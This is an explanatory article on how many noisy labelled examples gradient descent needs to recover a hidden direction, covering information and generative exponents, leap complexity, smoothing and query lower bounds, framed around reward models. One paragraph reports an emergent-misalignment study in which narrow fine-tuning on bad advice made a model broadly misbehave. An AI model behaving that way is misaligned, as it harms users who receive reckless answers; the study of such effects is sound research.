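# How many noisy examples gradient descent needs to find a hidden direction

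## The problem of finding a hidden direction from labelled examples

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that one layer of the network computes and passes to the next. The list has 4,096 entries in the smallest model of Meta's Llama 3 family and 16,384 in the largest, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Suppose that one direction in this space separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, so that an answer is more acceptable the further its vector points along it. The developers don't know this direction and have only a set of answers labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Some labels may be wrong, because they come from people, who tire and disagree, and from other models, which make mistakes. The problem is to determine how many labels the developers need to find the direction.

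Reward models, which score answers when developers train a language model on human feedback, are close to this setup. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard kind, in which the score is the dot product of the answer's vector with one learned vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same design as the default and uses the vector at the answer's last token (a word or word fragment). Developers find the learned vector by gradient descent, which means they measure the error on some labelled examples, adjust the vector slightly to reduce it, and repeat.

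### The single-index model

Statisticians study an idealised version of the problem under the name single-index model. Each input x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers (mean 0, variance 1). There is a hidden direction w\*, a vector of length 1, and the label is

y = f(w\*·x) + noise.

The input x affects the label only through the dot product w\*·x, called the "index" and written z from here on. The function f that turns z into a label is called the link function. Even if x is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the label depends on x along only one direction. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest form of the problem, in which the learner already knows f and has to find only w\*.

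The learner holds a guess w, also of length 1, and predicts f(w·x). Two common measures of error are the squared loss, (f(w·x) − y)², and the correlation loss, 1 − y·f(w·x), which falls as predictions and labels agree more. Expanding the squared loss gives three terms. The average of f(w·x)² is the same for every w of length 1, because w·x is always a standard Gaussian number, and y² does not depend on w. The remaining term, −2y·f(w·x), is twice the part of the correlation loss that depends on w. Gradient steps on the two losses therefore move w in the same direction on average, though individual steps differ in how noisy they are.

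Most of the theory studies one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the unit sphere. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses this method in general form. At each step, the learner takes a new example, computes the gradient of the loss on it, removes the part of the gradient that points along w, takes a small step downhill, and rescales w to length 1. It then discards the example, so the number of steps equals the number of labelled examples used.

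Before that last projection, the gradient on a single example is always a multiple of x. The vector x has length about √d, or 64 when d is 4,096, while its component along the hidden direction has a typical size of 1. Nearly all of each step is therefore perpendicular to the hidden direction, and progress has to come from a small bias that builds up over many steps while the perpendicular motion partly cancels.

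A single number, the overlap m = w·w\*, measures the learner's progress. It is the cosine of the angle between the guess w and the true direction w\*, so it equals 1 when the learner has found the direction and 0 when the guess is perpendicular to it. Because the Gaussian distribution of the inputs is the same in every direction, the average loss depends on w only through m.

### Where a random start lies

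In high dimensions, a random guess w is almost perpendicular to the hidden direction w\*. If we rotate the axes so that w\* lies along the first one, the overlap is the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d, so the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size.

For d = 4,096 this gives 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89.1 degrees. For d = 16,384, the dimension of the largest Llama 3 model, it is 1/128. Much larger overlaps are too rare to rely on, because in 4,096 dimensions the chance that a random start has an overlap above 0.1 is less than one in ten billion.

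Half of all random starts have a negative overlap. When f is symmetric, meaning f(z) = f(−z), this does no harm because w\* and −w\* produce the same labels, so no method could tell them apart. For other link functions, the sign can matter. Ben Arous and colleagues simplify the problem by considering only starts with positive overlap.

A learner achieves weak recovery when its overlap exceeds a positive constant, such as 0.1, that stays fixed as d grows. It achieves strong recovery when the overlap approaches 1. Definitions vary slightly, and *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) lets the threshold for weak recovery shrink with the logarithm of d. Weak recovery marks the end of what Ben Arous and colleagues call the search phase, in which the overlap stays near zero, and the start of the descent phase, in which it rises quickly.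 *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) also describes weak recovery as the computational bottleneck in its summary of research on one-pass SGD and its variants.

A learner can also partly align with the hidden direction without ever fully recovering it. Ben Arous and colleagues work out a case in which the learner assumes a slightly wrong link function, with the wrong sign on one term. The average loss is then −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, which is lowest at m = 1/√2. Training leaves the equator easily, but stops improving once it reaches an angle of 45 degrees from the hidden direction.

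### How a link function looks from far away

When w is nearly perpendicular to w\*, the shape of f determines how much the learner can detect. The learner computes u = w·x, and z = w\*·x determines the label. Both are standard Gaussian with correlation m, so z = m·u + √(1 − m²)·g, where g is another standard Gaussian, independent of u.

If the link is f(z) = z, the label averaged over g is m·u, which is the true relationship shrunk by a factor of m. If f(z) = z² − 1, the average of z² for a given u is m²u² + 1 − m², so the average label is m²(u² − 1). This has the same shape as the true relationship but is shrunk by a factor of m². For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the same calculation gives m³(u³ − 3u).

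These functions belong to a family, the Hermite polynomials. The first four are

He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z,

and the degree-j member shrinks by exactly mʲ. At the random start in 4,096 dimensions, the linear term keeps 1/64 of its size, the quadratic term 1/4,096 and the cubic term 1/262,144. Other polynomials lack this property. Plain z³, for instance, is He₃ + 3He₁, a mixture whose two parts fade at different speeds.

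Any reasonable link function is a sum of Hermite polynomials,

f(z) = c₀ + c₁He₁(z) + (c₂/2!)He₂(z) + (c₃/3!)He₃(z) + …,

where the coefficient cⱼ is the average of f(z)·Heⱼ(z) over a standard Gaussian z. If one scales f so that f(z)² averages 1, the average correlation loss becomes, as Damian and colleagues derive,

L(m) = 1 − c₀² − c₁²m − (c₂²/2!)m² − (c₃²/3!)m³ − …

The constant c₀ says nothing about direction. Near m = 0 the first non-zero term after it outweighs all the rest, and its degree is the information exponent, k. Ben Arous and colleagues define k directly from the loss, as the order of the first derivative that does not vanish at m = 0, and for Gaussian inputs and a correctly specified link this is the same number. The calculation is short for the standard examples:

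| Link function | Coefficients | k |
|---|---|---|
| z | c₁ = average of z² = 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | c₁ ≈ 0.21 | 1 |
| z² − 1 | c₁ = 0; c₂ = average of (z² − 1)² = 2 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | c₁ = 3 − 3 = 0; c₂ = 0 by symmetry; c₃ = 6 | 3 |
| z³ | c₁ = average of z⁴ = 3 | 1 |

The last two rows show how sensitive the exponent is to changes in the function. Subtracting 3z from z³ removes the part of the signal that is detectable far from the hidden direction. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists a less obvious case, z²e^(−z²), a smooth function with two humps whose exponent is 4.

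The exponent k controls the slope of the loss at the start, which is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. With k = 1, the slope is the same at the equator as anywhere nearby. With k = 3 and m = 1/64, the slope is multiplied by 1/4,096, but the sideways noise in each step is no smaller, so one-pass SGD needs more examples as k grows. The exponent depends on the labels as given, so a learner can sometimes lower it by transforming them first. The lowest value it can reach this way is the generative exponent.

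In the opening example, k is naturally 1. Integration by parts shows that c₁ is the average slope of f, so any increasing link function has a positive c₁. If moving further along the direction always makes an answer more acceptable, the signal is therefore linear even far from the hidden direction. An exponent of 2 arises when both extremes are bad in the same way, for example when an answer can have too much or too little of some quality. Exponents of 3 and above require a cancellation like the one in z³ − 3z. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless assumes k ≥ 3 to represent hard concepts, such as complex reasoning, that a model cannot learn from scratch. This is a modelling choice, and the paper does not measure the exponent of any real task.

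### Is there one direction to find?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's vector space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with making the term popular, and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are.

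The supporting cases include sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, all of which matter for judging answers. The best-known counterexample comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which reports that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that two of the models use these circles to do arithmetic with dates. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes the circle for weekdays, having found that they behave like seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for models of this type, but accepts that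 directions approximate some human-interpretable features well.

The weak version has the opposite problem, since no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is actually a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of data at a time. They also propose separating whether a linear function of the vector can predict the feature from whether the model uses that direction to produce its output, since researchers often confuse the two. Finding a direction from labels requires only that a linear function can predict the feature, at least if the vectors stay fixed.

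Success then depends heavily on how one defines the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its internal vectors distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the experimenters labelled the pieces "my piece" and "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. A classifier for "acceptable" could likewise fail under one set of instructions to labellers and succeed under another.

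*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers evidence closer to fine-tuning. It studies why training a model on bad advice in a narrow area can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. In a 14-billion-parameter model with vectors of 5,120 numbers, Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subject areas by contrasting a reckless speaker with a cautious one, and the four sets overlapped heavily. Removing such a subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of equal size changed nothing. The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to instil, and the results come from only one model. Still, a handful of directions out of 5,120 is much closer to the single-index picture than to a change spread over the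 whole space.

Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the standard way of tuning a language model on preferences between answers implies a model in which one number determines the label. Yao and colleagues cite this result in support of their own set-up. But Kallus's number is a general function of the trained model's output probabilities and need not be a projection on a fixed direction. The paper therefore proves less than is suggested by its subtitle, which calls a language model "secretly a single-index model", and the results about overlap do not automatically carry over.

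### What the model leaves out

Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, unlike a round Gaussian cloud, and this changes the effective number of directions to search for the hidden one. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) extends the theory to that case. Yao and colleagues use a cloud stretched along one axis, which represents the dominant concept a model has learned before seeing any labels. Text is also a sequence of vectors. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) defines an information exponent for sequences and finds that giving the network each token's position can only lower it.

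Acceptability may well have several components, such as honesty and harmlessness, each with its own direction. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the true reward as a sum of single-index parts, one for each task. This raises the question of whether learning one direction damages the others, which does not arise in the basic model. Learners that do not know the link function also need a further stage of training. Higuchi and colleagues have a two-layer network first find the direction and then fit the shape of the reward along it.

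The restriction to the sphere is mostly there to make proofs easier. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes that the restriction can fail to capture how ordinary SGD behaves in some settings, but proves a lower bound on the number of steps ordinary SGD needs that depends on the same exponent.

Two simplifications matter more for language models. First, the single-index model treats the vectors as fixed, whereas fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network and so changes the vectors during training. The single-index model most directly describes the case in which developers freeze the network and train only the final direction. Second, the basic model assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge and that the noise is unrelated to the input. A pretrained model starts with some knowledge of the concept, and human or AI labellers make mistakes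 that follow a pattern. Theorists have since studied both.

Three kinds of evidence bear on how well the idealisation matches practice. Theorems give the number of examples needed as a function of dimension, exponent, noise and starting overlap. Papers that prove these theorems often include simulations, and those by Ben Arous and colleagues use 3,000 dimensions, not far below the 4,096 of a small language model. Experiments on language models replace the Gaussian cloud with real text, but nobody knows the true direction, so researchers measure accuracy on held-out examples instead of the overlap. Published training recipes record how many labels developers used for models they released. These recipes come from the largest systems, but they rarely show what would have happened with half as many labels.

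## Theorems on one-pass training from a random start

A single gradient step changes the overlap m in three ways, and comparing their sizes gives the length of the plateau. Suppose the learner uses the correlation loss and a step size γ. On each example it computes v, the downhill direction perpendicular to w, and moves to w + γv. By Pythagoras' theorem this vector has length √(1 + γ²|v|²), so rescaling it to length 1 gives the new overlap

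m′ = (m + γ v·w\*) / √(1 + γ²|v|²) ≈ m + γ v·w\* − ½γ²|v|²m.

The average of the term γ v·w\* pulls the guess towards the hidden direction, while its random part differs from example to example. The last term shrinks the overlap. Damian and colleagues use this expansion to give a short, informal derivation of the thresholds that Ben Arous and colleagues had proved.

### Pull, noise and shrinkage

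The pull comes from the slope of the average loss. Near the equator only the first non-zero Hermite term matters, and differentiating it gives

average of v·w\* ≈ C·mᵏ⁻¹, with C = cₖ²/(k − 1)!.

The noise does not shrink in this way near the equator. For the cubic link (z³ − 3z)/√6, scaled so that its square averages 1, a typical random start in 1,000 dimensions has m² = 1/1,000 and a pull of 3m², or 0.003. The standard deviation of v·w\* is about 4.6, some 1,500 times larger, so a single example is almost useless. Over T examples, however, the total pull grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only in proportion to √T.

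The components of v in the other directions shrink the overlap. There are about d of them, each of ordinary size, so |v|² is roughly d, and rescaling reduces the learner's overlap by a fraction ½γ²d. This loss is small, but it has the same sign at every step, so it does not average out.

### The largest safe step

Progress requires the pull, γmᵏ⁻¹, to exceed the shrinkage, ½γ²dm. Leaving out constants, the largest safe step is

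γ ≈ mᵏ⁻²/d.

With this step the overlap grows by about m²ᵏ⁻³/d per example, so doubling it takes about d/m²ᵏ⁻⁴ examples. The three cases behave very differently.

For k = 1, a doubling takes dm² examples, so most of the data is used in the last few doublings and there is no real plateau. For k = 2, every doubling takes about d examples, and a learner in 1,000 dimensions needs about five doublings. The number of doublings grows as log d, which is why the total scales as d log d.

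For k = 3, doubling m takes d/m² examples. This is d² at the start and falls to a quarter with each doubling, so the first doubling uses three quarters of the total. In 1,000 dimensions, it reduces the angle between the guess and the hidden direction from 88.2 to 86.4 degrees. The loss falls only from about 0.99997 to 0.99975, so the loss curve looks almost flat.

The noise that builds up during one doubling is about γ√T. With the values above, this is 1/√d for every k and m, the same as the overlap of a random start. So at the beginning all three effects are the same size, and luck matters a good deal. Once the overlap is several times larger, the noise hardly matters.

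A learner with a fixed step must choose one that is safe along the whole path. That is about 1/d for k = 1 and k = 2, and d^(−k/2) for larger k, where the start is the most dangerous point. The number of examples comes out the same:

| k | Fixed step | Examples | d = 1,000 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/d | d | 1,000 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 1/d | d log d | about 7,000 | about 34,000 |
| 3 | d^(−3/2) | d² | 1 million | 17 million |
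| 4 | d^(−2) | d³ | 1 billion | 69 billion |

These figures leave out constants, which can be large. In simulations in 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues gave each run 300,000 examples for f(z) = z², about 12 times d log d, and 90 million for z³ − 3z, about 10 times d². The table is therefore more useful for comparing rows than for estimating how many examples a run needs.

### The thresholds and their proof

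The formal theorems concern the limit of large d. Starting from a random guess with positive overlap, one-pass SGD with a suitable step size reaches an overlap close to 1 if the number of examples is much larger than

- d for k = 1,
- d(log d)² for k = 2,
- dᵏ⁻¹(log d)² for k ≥ 3.

A companion theorem shows that the overlap stays near zero throughout training if the number of examples is much smaller than d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, or dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of log d for k = 2 and (log d)² for k ≥ 3. In 1,000 dimensions, (log d)² is about 48, which is not trivial but is small beside the factor of 1,000 between d and d². The extra logarithms arise because the proof uses slightly smaller steps to control the shrinkage when some gradients are unusually long. Ben Arous and colleagues expect d log d to be the true threshold for k = 2, and they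 cite independent work that reached it for the link function |z|.

For k = 1, training on a large enough constant multiple of d examples brings the overlap close to 1, but no fixed multiple brings it to 1. This limit comes from the data rather than from SGD. Even an estimate of a Gaussian's mean from a number of examples proportional to d stays at a fixed angle to the true mean.

The theorems rest on two assumptions. Assumption A is that the average loss falls strictly as m rises from 0 to 1, so moving toward the hidden direction always lowers it. This always holds when the inputs are Gaussian and the learner knows the link function, because the Hermite coefficients enter the loss as squares. If the learner assumes a link function g that differs from the true one, f, the squares are replaced by products of the coefficients of f and g, which can be zero or negative. For example, if the learner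 fits a straight line to labels generated by z² − 1, every product is zero, the average loss is the same everywhere, and the guess wanders over the sphere indefinitely. A linear reward score would have the same problem with a quality that is equally bad at both extremes. Nobody can check assumption A from data alone, because it concerns the unknown distribution that produced the labels.

Assumption B requires the gradient noise to have bounded variance along the hidden direction and a total length of about √d, without rare, enormous outliers. Gaussian inputs meet this condition if the slope of f grows no faster than a polynomial and the label noise, which need not be Gaussian, has a finite moment of order slightly above four.

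The results extend beyond the basic model to logistic regression, the standard method for two-valued labels. The average loss there is exactly linear in m, so k = 1. For the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels of the opening example, the theory therefore predicts that training needs a number of labels proportional to d and has no long plateau. The results also cover problems without labels, such as finding the axis between two overlapping Gaussian clusters on opposite sides of the origin. That problem has k = 1 if one cluster is larger than the other and k = 2 if they are equal.

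*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* extends the upper thresholds to a simplified attention layer, the component that language models use to combine information from different tokens. The required numbers of examples are d, d(log d)² and dᵏ⁻¹, where k is the exponent for sequences. For example, a product of the projections of two tokens has exponent 2. The landscape is less benign than in the basic model because it can contain local minima.

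### Search and descent

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that once the overlap has reached some fixed value, such as 0.1, the remaining descent to an overlap near 1 takes at most a constant times d examples for any exponent k. For k = 1, leaving the equator also takes on the order of d examples. For k = 2 and k = 3, leaving the equator uses nearly all the examples when d is large, and the share used in the descent falls like 1/log d for k = 2 and like 1/d for k = 3.

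In the simulations too, runs with the same settings left the plateau at quite different times when they started at random. Runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 all converged quickly and stayed close to the curve for the average loss, and z² and z³ − 3z behaved much alike. This follows from the noise calculation above, in which an accumulated error of 1/√d is as large as the signal at a random start but negligible at 0.5. For the same reason, a head start from pretraining could greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

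### The plateau in the physics of the 1990s

Physicists had studied plateaus of this kind long before anyone defined the information exponent. In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analysed a "student" network trained on the outputs of a "teacher" network, with each example used once. They tracked the overlaps between the weight vectors of the two networks rather than thousands of individual weights. In the limit of large input dimension, these few overlaps obey exact differential equations in which time is the number of examples divided by the dimension.

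Their standard case has three hidden units in each network. The student's three units quickly become nearly identical, each with an overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher unit, and the error plateaus near 0.02. This state is unstable, and small differences from the random start grow exponentially until each student unit specialises in one teacher unit. For small steps, the time on the plateau is inversely proportional to the step size.

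This plateau has a different cause from the one at the equator. Saad and Solla's student has already found the average of the teacher's directions and is stuck because its units are interchangeable, whereas a single-index learner has found nothing. But the mathematics is closely related, because in both cases the pull vanishes at an unstable point and a tiny initial deviation has to grow before the error falls. The exponential growth in Saad and Solla's model resembles the case k = 2. Extra student units do not help, at least with small steps. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) gives the student more hidden units than its two-unit teacher and finds a plateau of the same height whose length is proportional to the number of student units.

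The physicists measured time in examples per dimension. On that scale, the search takes constant time for k = 1, log d for k = 2 and dᵏ⁻² for k ≥ 3. Their differential equations let d go to infinity first, which makes the overlap of a random start exactly zero. For k ≥ 2, the pull vanishes at zero overlap, so the single-index learner's overlap stays at zero in this limit. To analyze the search, the later theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues had to keep track of the random start's overlap at finite d, which is about 1/√d.

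### Several hidden directions

If the label depends on several directions, finding one can make the next one easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, illustrate this with inputs made of d random signs, of which only four affect the label. They compare two functions:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Both functions have the same degree and depend on the same four inputs. But a two-layer network trained by one-pass SGD learns the first, called a staircase, in about d steps and needs about d³ steps to learn the second.

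This happens because the gradient that z₁z₂z₃z₄ gives any one of the four weights is proportional to the product of the other three. Each weight is about 1/√d at the start, so the gradient is about d^(−3/2). In the staircase, the term z₁ gives the first weight a full-strength gradient. Once that weight is large, the term z₁z₂ gives the second weight a gradient almost as large, and so on for the later terms.

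The leap complexity of a function written as a sum of products is the largest number of new variables that any product introduces, with the products ordered to make this number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has leap 4, because its successive products introduce one, two and four new variables. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the variables, and each new variable counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The leap of Heₖ(z₁) is therefore k, which equals its information exponent.

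The two measures differ when a function begins with an easy term, because the information exponent describes only the start of training. The term z₁ gives the example with leap 4 an exponent of 1. A learner would learn that term quickly and then plateau for a long time. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, for all but a negligible set of functions, the total number of one-pass steps is about d to the power of leap − 1, or about d if that is larger. For a product of six variables, this means d⁵ steps. Adding the product of the first three variables as an intermediate stair reduces the number to d², and a full staircase reduces it to d. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, need at least d⁶ examples in all three cases.

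They prove a narrower result, for a two-layer network whose layers are trained one after the other, with the first layer's weights clipped during training. The hidden directions must lie along the coordinate axes, and the products must be nested, each containing the one before it and adding at least two new degrees. In a simulation closer to ordinary practice, they trained both layers of a 300-unit network together, in 100 dimensions, on a function whose terms multiply the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The error fell in separate steps, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ examples, as expected for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

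The loss can fall in steps even without these simplifications. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a target with many perpendicular directions and a network whose starting weights have the usual size, so its units influence one another from the beginning. The network first fits the average label, then finds the subspace that contains the hidden directions, and finally separates the individual directions. If there are r directions, these stages end at times of order 1/r, 1 and r, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a slightly modified gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, on a fixed set of more than d³ examples, so it gives no threshold for one-pass SGD. Ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a simulation with 100 dimensions, 20 directions and 50,000 examples.

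When the task is judging answers, the difficulty of learning depends largely on how the components of acceptability combine. If an answer is acceptable only when it is both honest and harmless, and each quality is coded as +1 or −1, the label is (z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ − 1)/2. This function has leap 1, so requiring several qualities at once creates no long plateau. Learning is harder when no component affects the average label by itself, as in a product of four signs. When there are several directions, a flat loss curve can mean either that the learner has found them all or that it has yet to find the rest.

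### Ordinary SGD without the sphere

The derivation above relied on rescaling w after every step, which developers do not normally do when training a language model. The impossibility theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues also requires very small steps for k ≥ 3. With steps of order 1/d, their argument gives a much weaker result, ruling out success only below about d^(k/2) examples. One could therefore object that the long plateau results from the rescaling and the small steps.

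*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, by Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir, answers most of this objection. In the simplest case the network has a single unit, and the gradient on one example is the input x multiplied by a number a. After T steps the weight vector is its starting value plus a sum of such multiples. If the numbers a were constants, this sum would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and its cosine with the hidden direction would stay near 1/√d however long it ran. In training, a depends on the current input and on all earlier ones. The main technical result is that the weights still behave like a random walk if the average gradient is weak and if rare, very large values of a do not dominate.

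Without rescaling, motion in the other directions makes w longer, so w needs a larger component along the hidden direction to reach the same cosine. When w is rescaled to stay on the sphere, the same motion shrinks that component.

For two-layer networks trained by ordinary SGD on Gaussian inputs, Barzilai and Shamir prove that the loss stays close to its starting value for dᵏ⁻¹ steps, or d steps when k = 1, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The result allows step sizes up to about 1/√d, so small steps are not the cause of the plateau either. In 1,000 dimensions with k = 3, this limit is about 0.03, compared with 0.00003 in the earlier theorem.

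The theorem assumes the correlation loss, one example per step and a target with bounded values. The bound excludes z³ − 3z but allows z²e^(−z²), which has an exponent of 4. A second version covers deep networks, including transformers, but requires the input dimension to be much larger than the square of the first layer's width. A language model's layers are usually about as wide as the vectors that enter them, so this version does not cover full fine-tuning. It also assumes that the largest gradients do not grow relative to typical ones as d increases. The paper calls this assumption reasonable but does not prove it for deep networks.

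*Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* provides upper bounds showing that ordinary SGD succeeds on single-index models once it has enough examples, which a lower bound cannot show. Together, the two papers make it hard to argue that the result depends on the sphere, at least for one hidden direction and a small network.

Barzilai and Shamir also give an example in which the information exponent is badly misleading. The label is the sine of u·x, where the vector u has length √d. The information exponent is 1, but two-layer networks of this kind need more steps than any power of d. The sine oscillates so fast that its average slope is exponentially small in d, and so is the constant C in the pull. The thresholds d, d log d and dᵏ⁻¹ hold for a link function that stays fixed as the dimension grows.

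The bound applies to a learner that uses the labels unchanged and sees each example only once. A learner that transforms the labels first, or reuses examples, can find the direction with fewer than dᵏ⁻¹ examples.

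## Theorems on what a better algorithm can save

Any learner needs on the order of d examples to find the hidden direction, because the direction has about d unknown components. That many is also enough with unlimited computing time, because a learner could test a fine grid of directions covering the sphere and keep the one that best explains the labels. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a search comes within a distance ε of the hidden direction with about d/ε² examples. But the search is slow, because the number of grid points is exponential in d. The gap between d and the dᵏ⁻¹ examples that one-pass SGD needs comes either from the limits of fast computation or from SGD's own inefficiency.

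### Statistical queries

Nobody knows how to prove such limits for all fast algorithms, so theorists prove them for restricted families. In the statistical query model, the learner submits a function q(x, y) and receives the average of q over the whole population, with an error of up to τ, but never sees individual examples. Since an average over n examples is typically off by about 1/√n, theorists treat an algorithm that needs accuracy τ as needing about 1/τ² examples.

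A correlational query has the form q = y·h(x), so it measures only how the label correlates with some function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss seems to use only such queries, because the gradient on one example is proportional to (f(w·x) − y)·f′(w·x)·x, where the only term containing the label is y times a function of x.

The lower bound for correlational queries holds because many candidate directions are nearly perpendicular. There is a large set of candidates in which every pair has a cosine of about 1/√d. The degree-k Hermite term raises this cosine to the k-th power, so the labels from two candidates have a correlation of only about d^(−k/2). One function h cannot correlate noticeably with many nearly uncorrelated functions. If τ² is larger than d^(−k/2), the answer "zero" is therefore within the permitted error for almost every candidate, and each query rules out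 only a few. The set contains more candidates than any power of d, so a fast learner needs τ² of about d^(−k/2), which corresponds to about d^(k/2) examples.

For k = 3 and d = 4,096, this is about 262,000 examples, compared with 17 million for one-pass SGD. Converting τ to a number of examples is a heuristic, because the model allows the worst possible error within τ, while sampling noise is not adversarial.

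### Smoothing the loss

Damian and colleagues (2023) reach the correlational bound with a modified SGD. They replace the loss at w with its average over the points (w + λr)/√(1 + λ²), where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. When λ is well above 1, these points lie far from w.

For k = 3, the informative part of the loss is m³, and smoothing turns it into the average of (m + λ r·w\*)³, divided by about λ³. The odd powers of r·w\* average to zero and its square averages about 1/d, which leaves

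(m³ + 3λ²m/d)/λ³.

The new term is linear in m, so its slope does not vanish at the equator. At a random start, smoothing reduces the slope by a factor of about λ. It reduces the noise by a factor of about λ³, because the gradients at the different points largely cancel. In 4,096 dimensions with λ = 8, the slope falls 8-fold and the noise about 512-fold, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises 64-fold.

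The theorem gives a total of about dᵏ⁻¹/λ²ᵏ⁻⁴ examples for any λ between 1 and d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Setting λ to d^(1/4) reduces this to d^(k/2). With that λ and k = 3, progress is slowest at an overlap of about d^(−1/4), rather than at the random start. In 4,096 dimensions, this overlap corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and between 256 and 8,192 dimensions, the number of examples needed to reach m² = 0.5 grew roughly as d^(k/2).

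When λ is very large, smoothing removes the need for a search. For k = 3, the smoothed gradient then approaches the average of y(|x|² − d − 2)x over the examples, which weights each input by its label and by how unusually long it is. With d^(3/2) examples, this average has an overlap of about d^(−1/4) with the hidden direction, and unsmoothed SGD can continue from there.

Smoothing does not improve the exponent for k = 1 or k = 2. The method also assumes that the learner knows the link function. Damian and colleagues conjecture that the noise in ordinary minibatch SGD could smooth the loss by itself, given the right learning rate and batch size.

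### Transforming the labels

A learner can also replace each label y with T(y), for some function T, before computing any correlations. The generative exponent s is the smallest information exponent that any T can produce. Damian and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, also define it without using T. Suppose we average Heⱼ(z) over all inputs that share a label. Then s is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which this average is nonzero for at least some labels.

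For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero. Cubing the label changes this, because

y³z = z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴,

which averages 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. The cubed label has a linear component, so the exponent falls from 3 to 1. The reason is that a label of 10 can come only from a z of about 2.6, whereas a label between −2 and 2 could come from three values of z, whose average has the opposite sign to the label. In the average of yz, these two groups cancel exactly. Cubing gives the large labels more weight and upsets the balance.

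With an exponent of 1, averaging T(y)x over the examples gives a vector along w\* plus noise. If the labels are cubed, a short calculation shows that the average needs about 111d examples, or 450,000 in 4,096 dimensions, to come within 45 degrees of w\*, because a few enormous labels dominate it. Another transformation replaces labels above 2 by 1, labels below −2 by −1 and all others by 0. It needs about 3.9d examples, or 16,000, which is still proportional to d but nearly thirty times fewer.

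For every polynomial link function, s is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. Since Heₖ has information exponent k, the gap between k and s can be arbitrarily large. The gap is infinite for y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The average label is then zero for every z, so no correlational method can learn anything, but squaring the labels gives an exponent of 2. For z²e^(−z²), s = k = 4, so no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent.

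Transforming the labels saves nothing when they take only two values, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Any function of a two-valued label only shifts and rescales it, so s always equals k.

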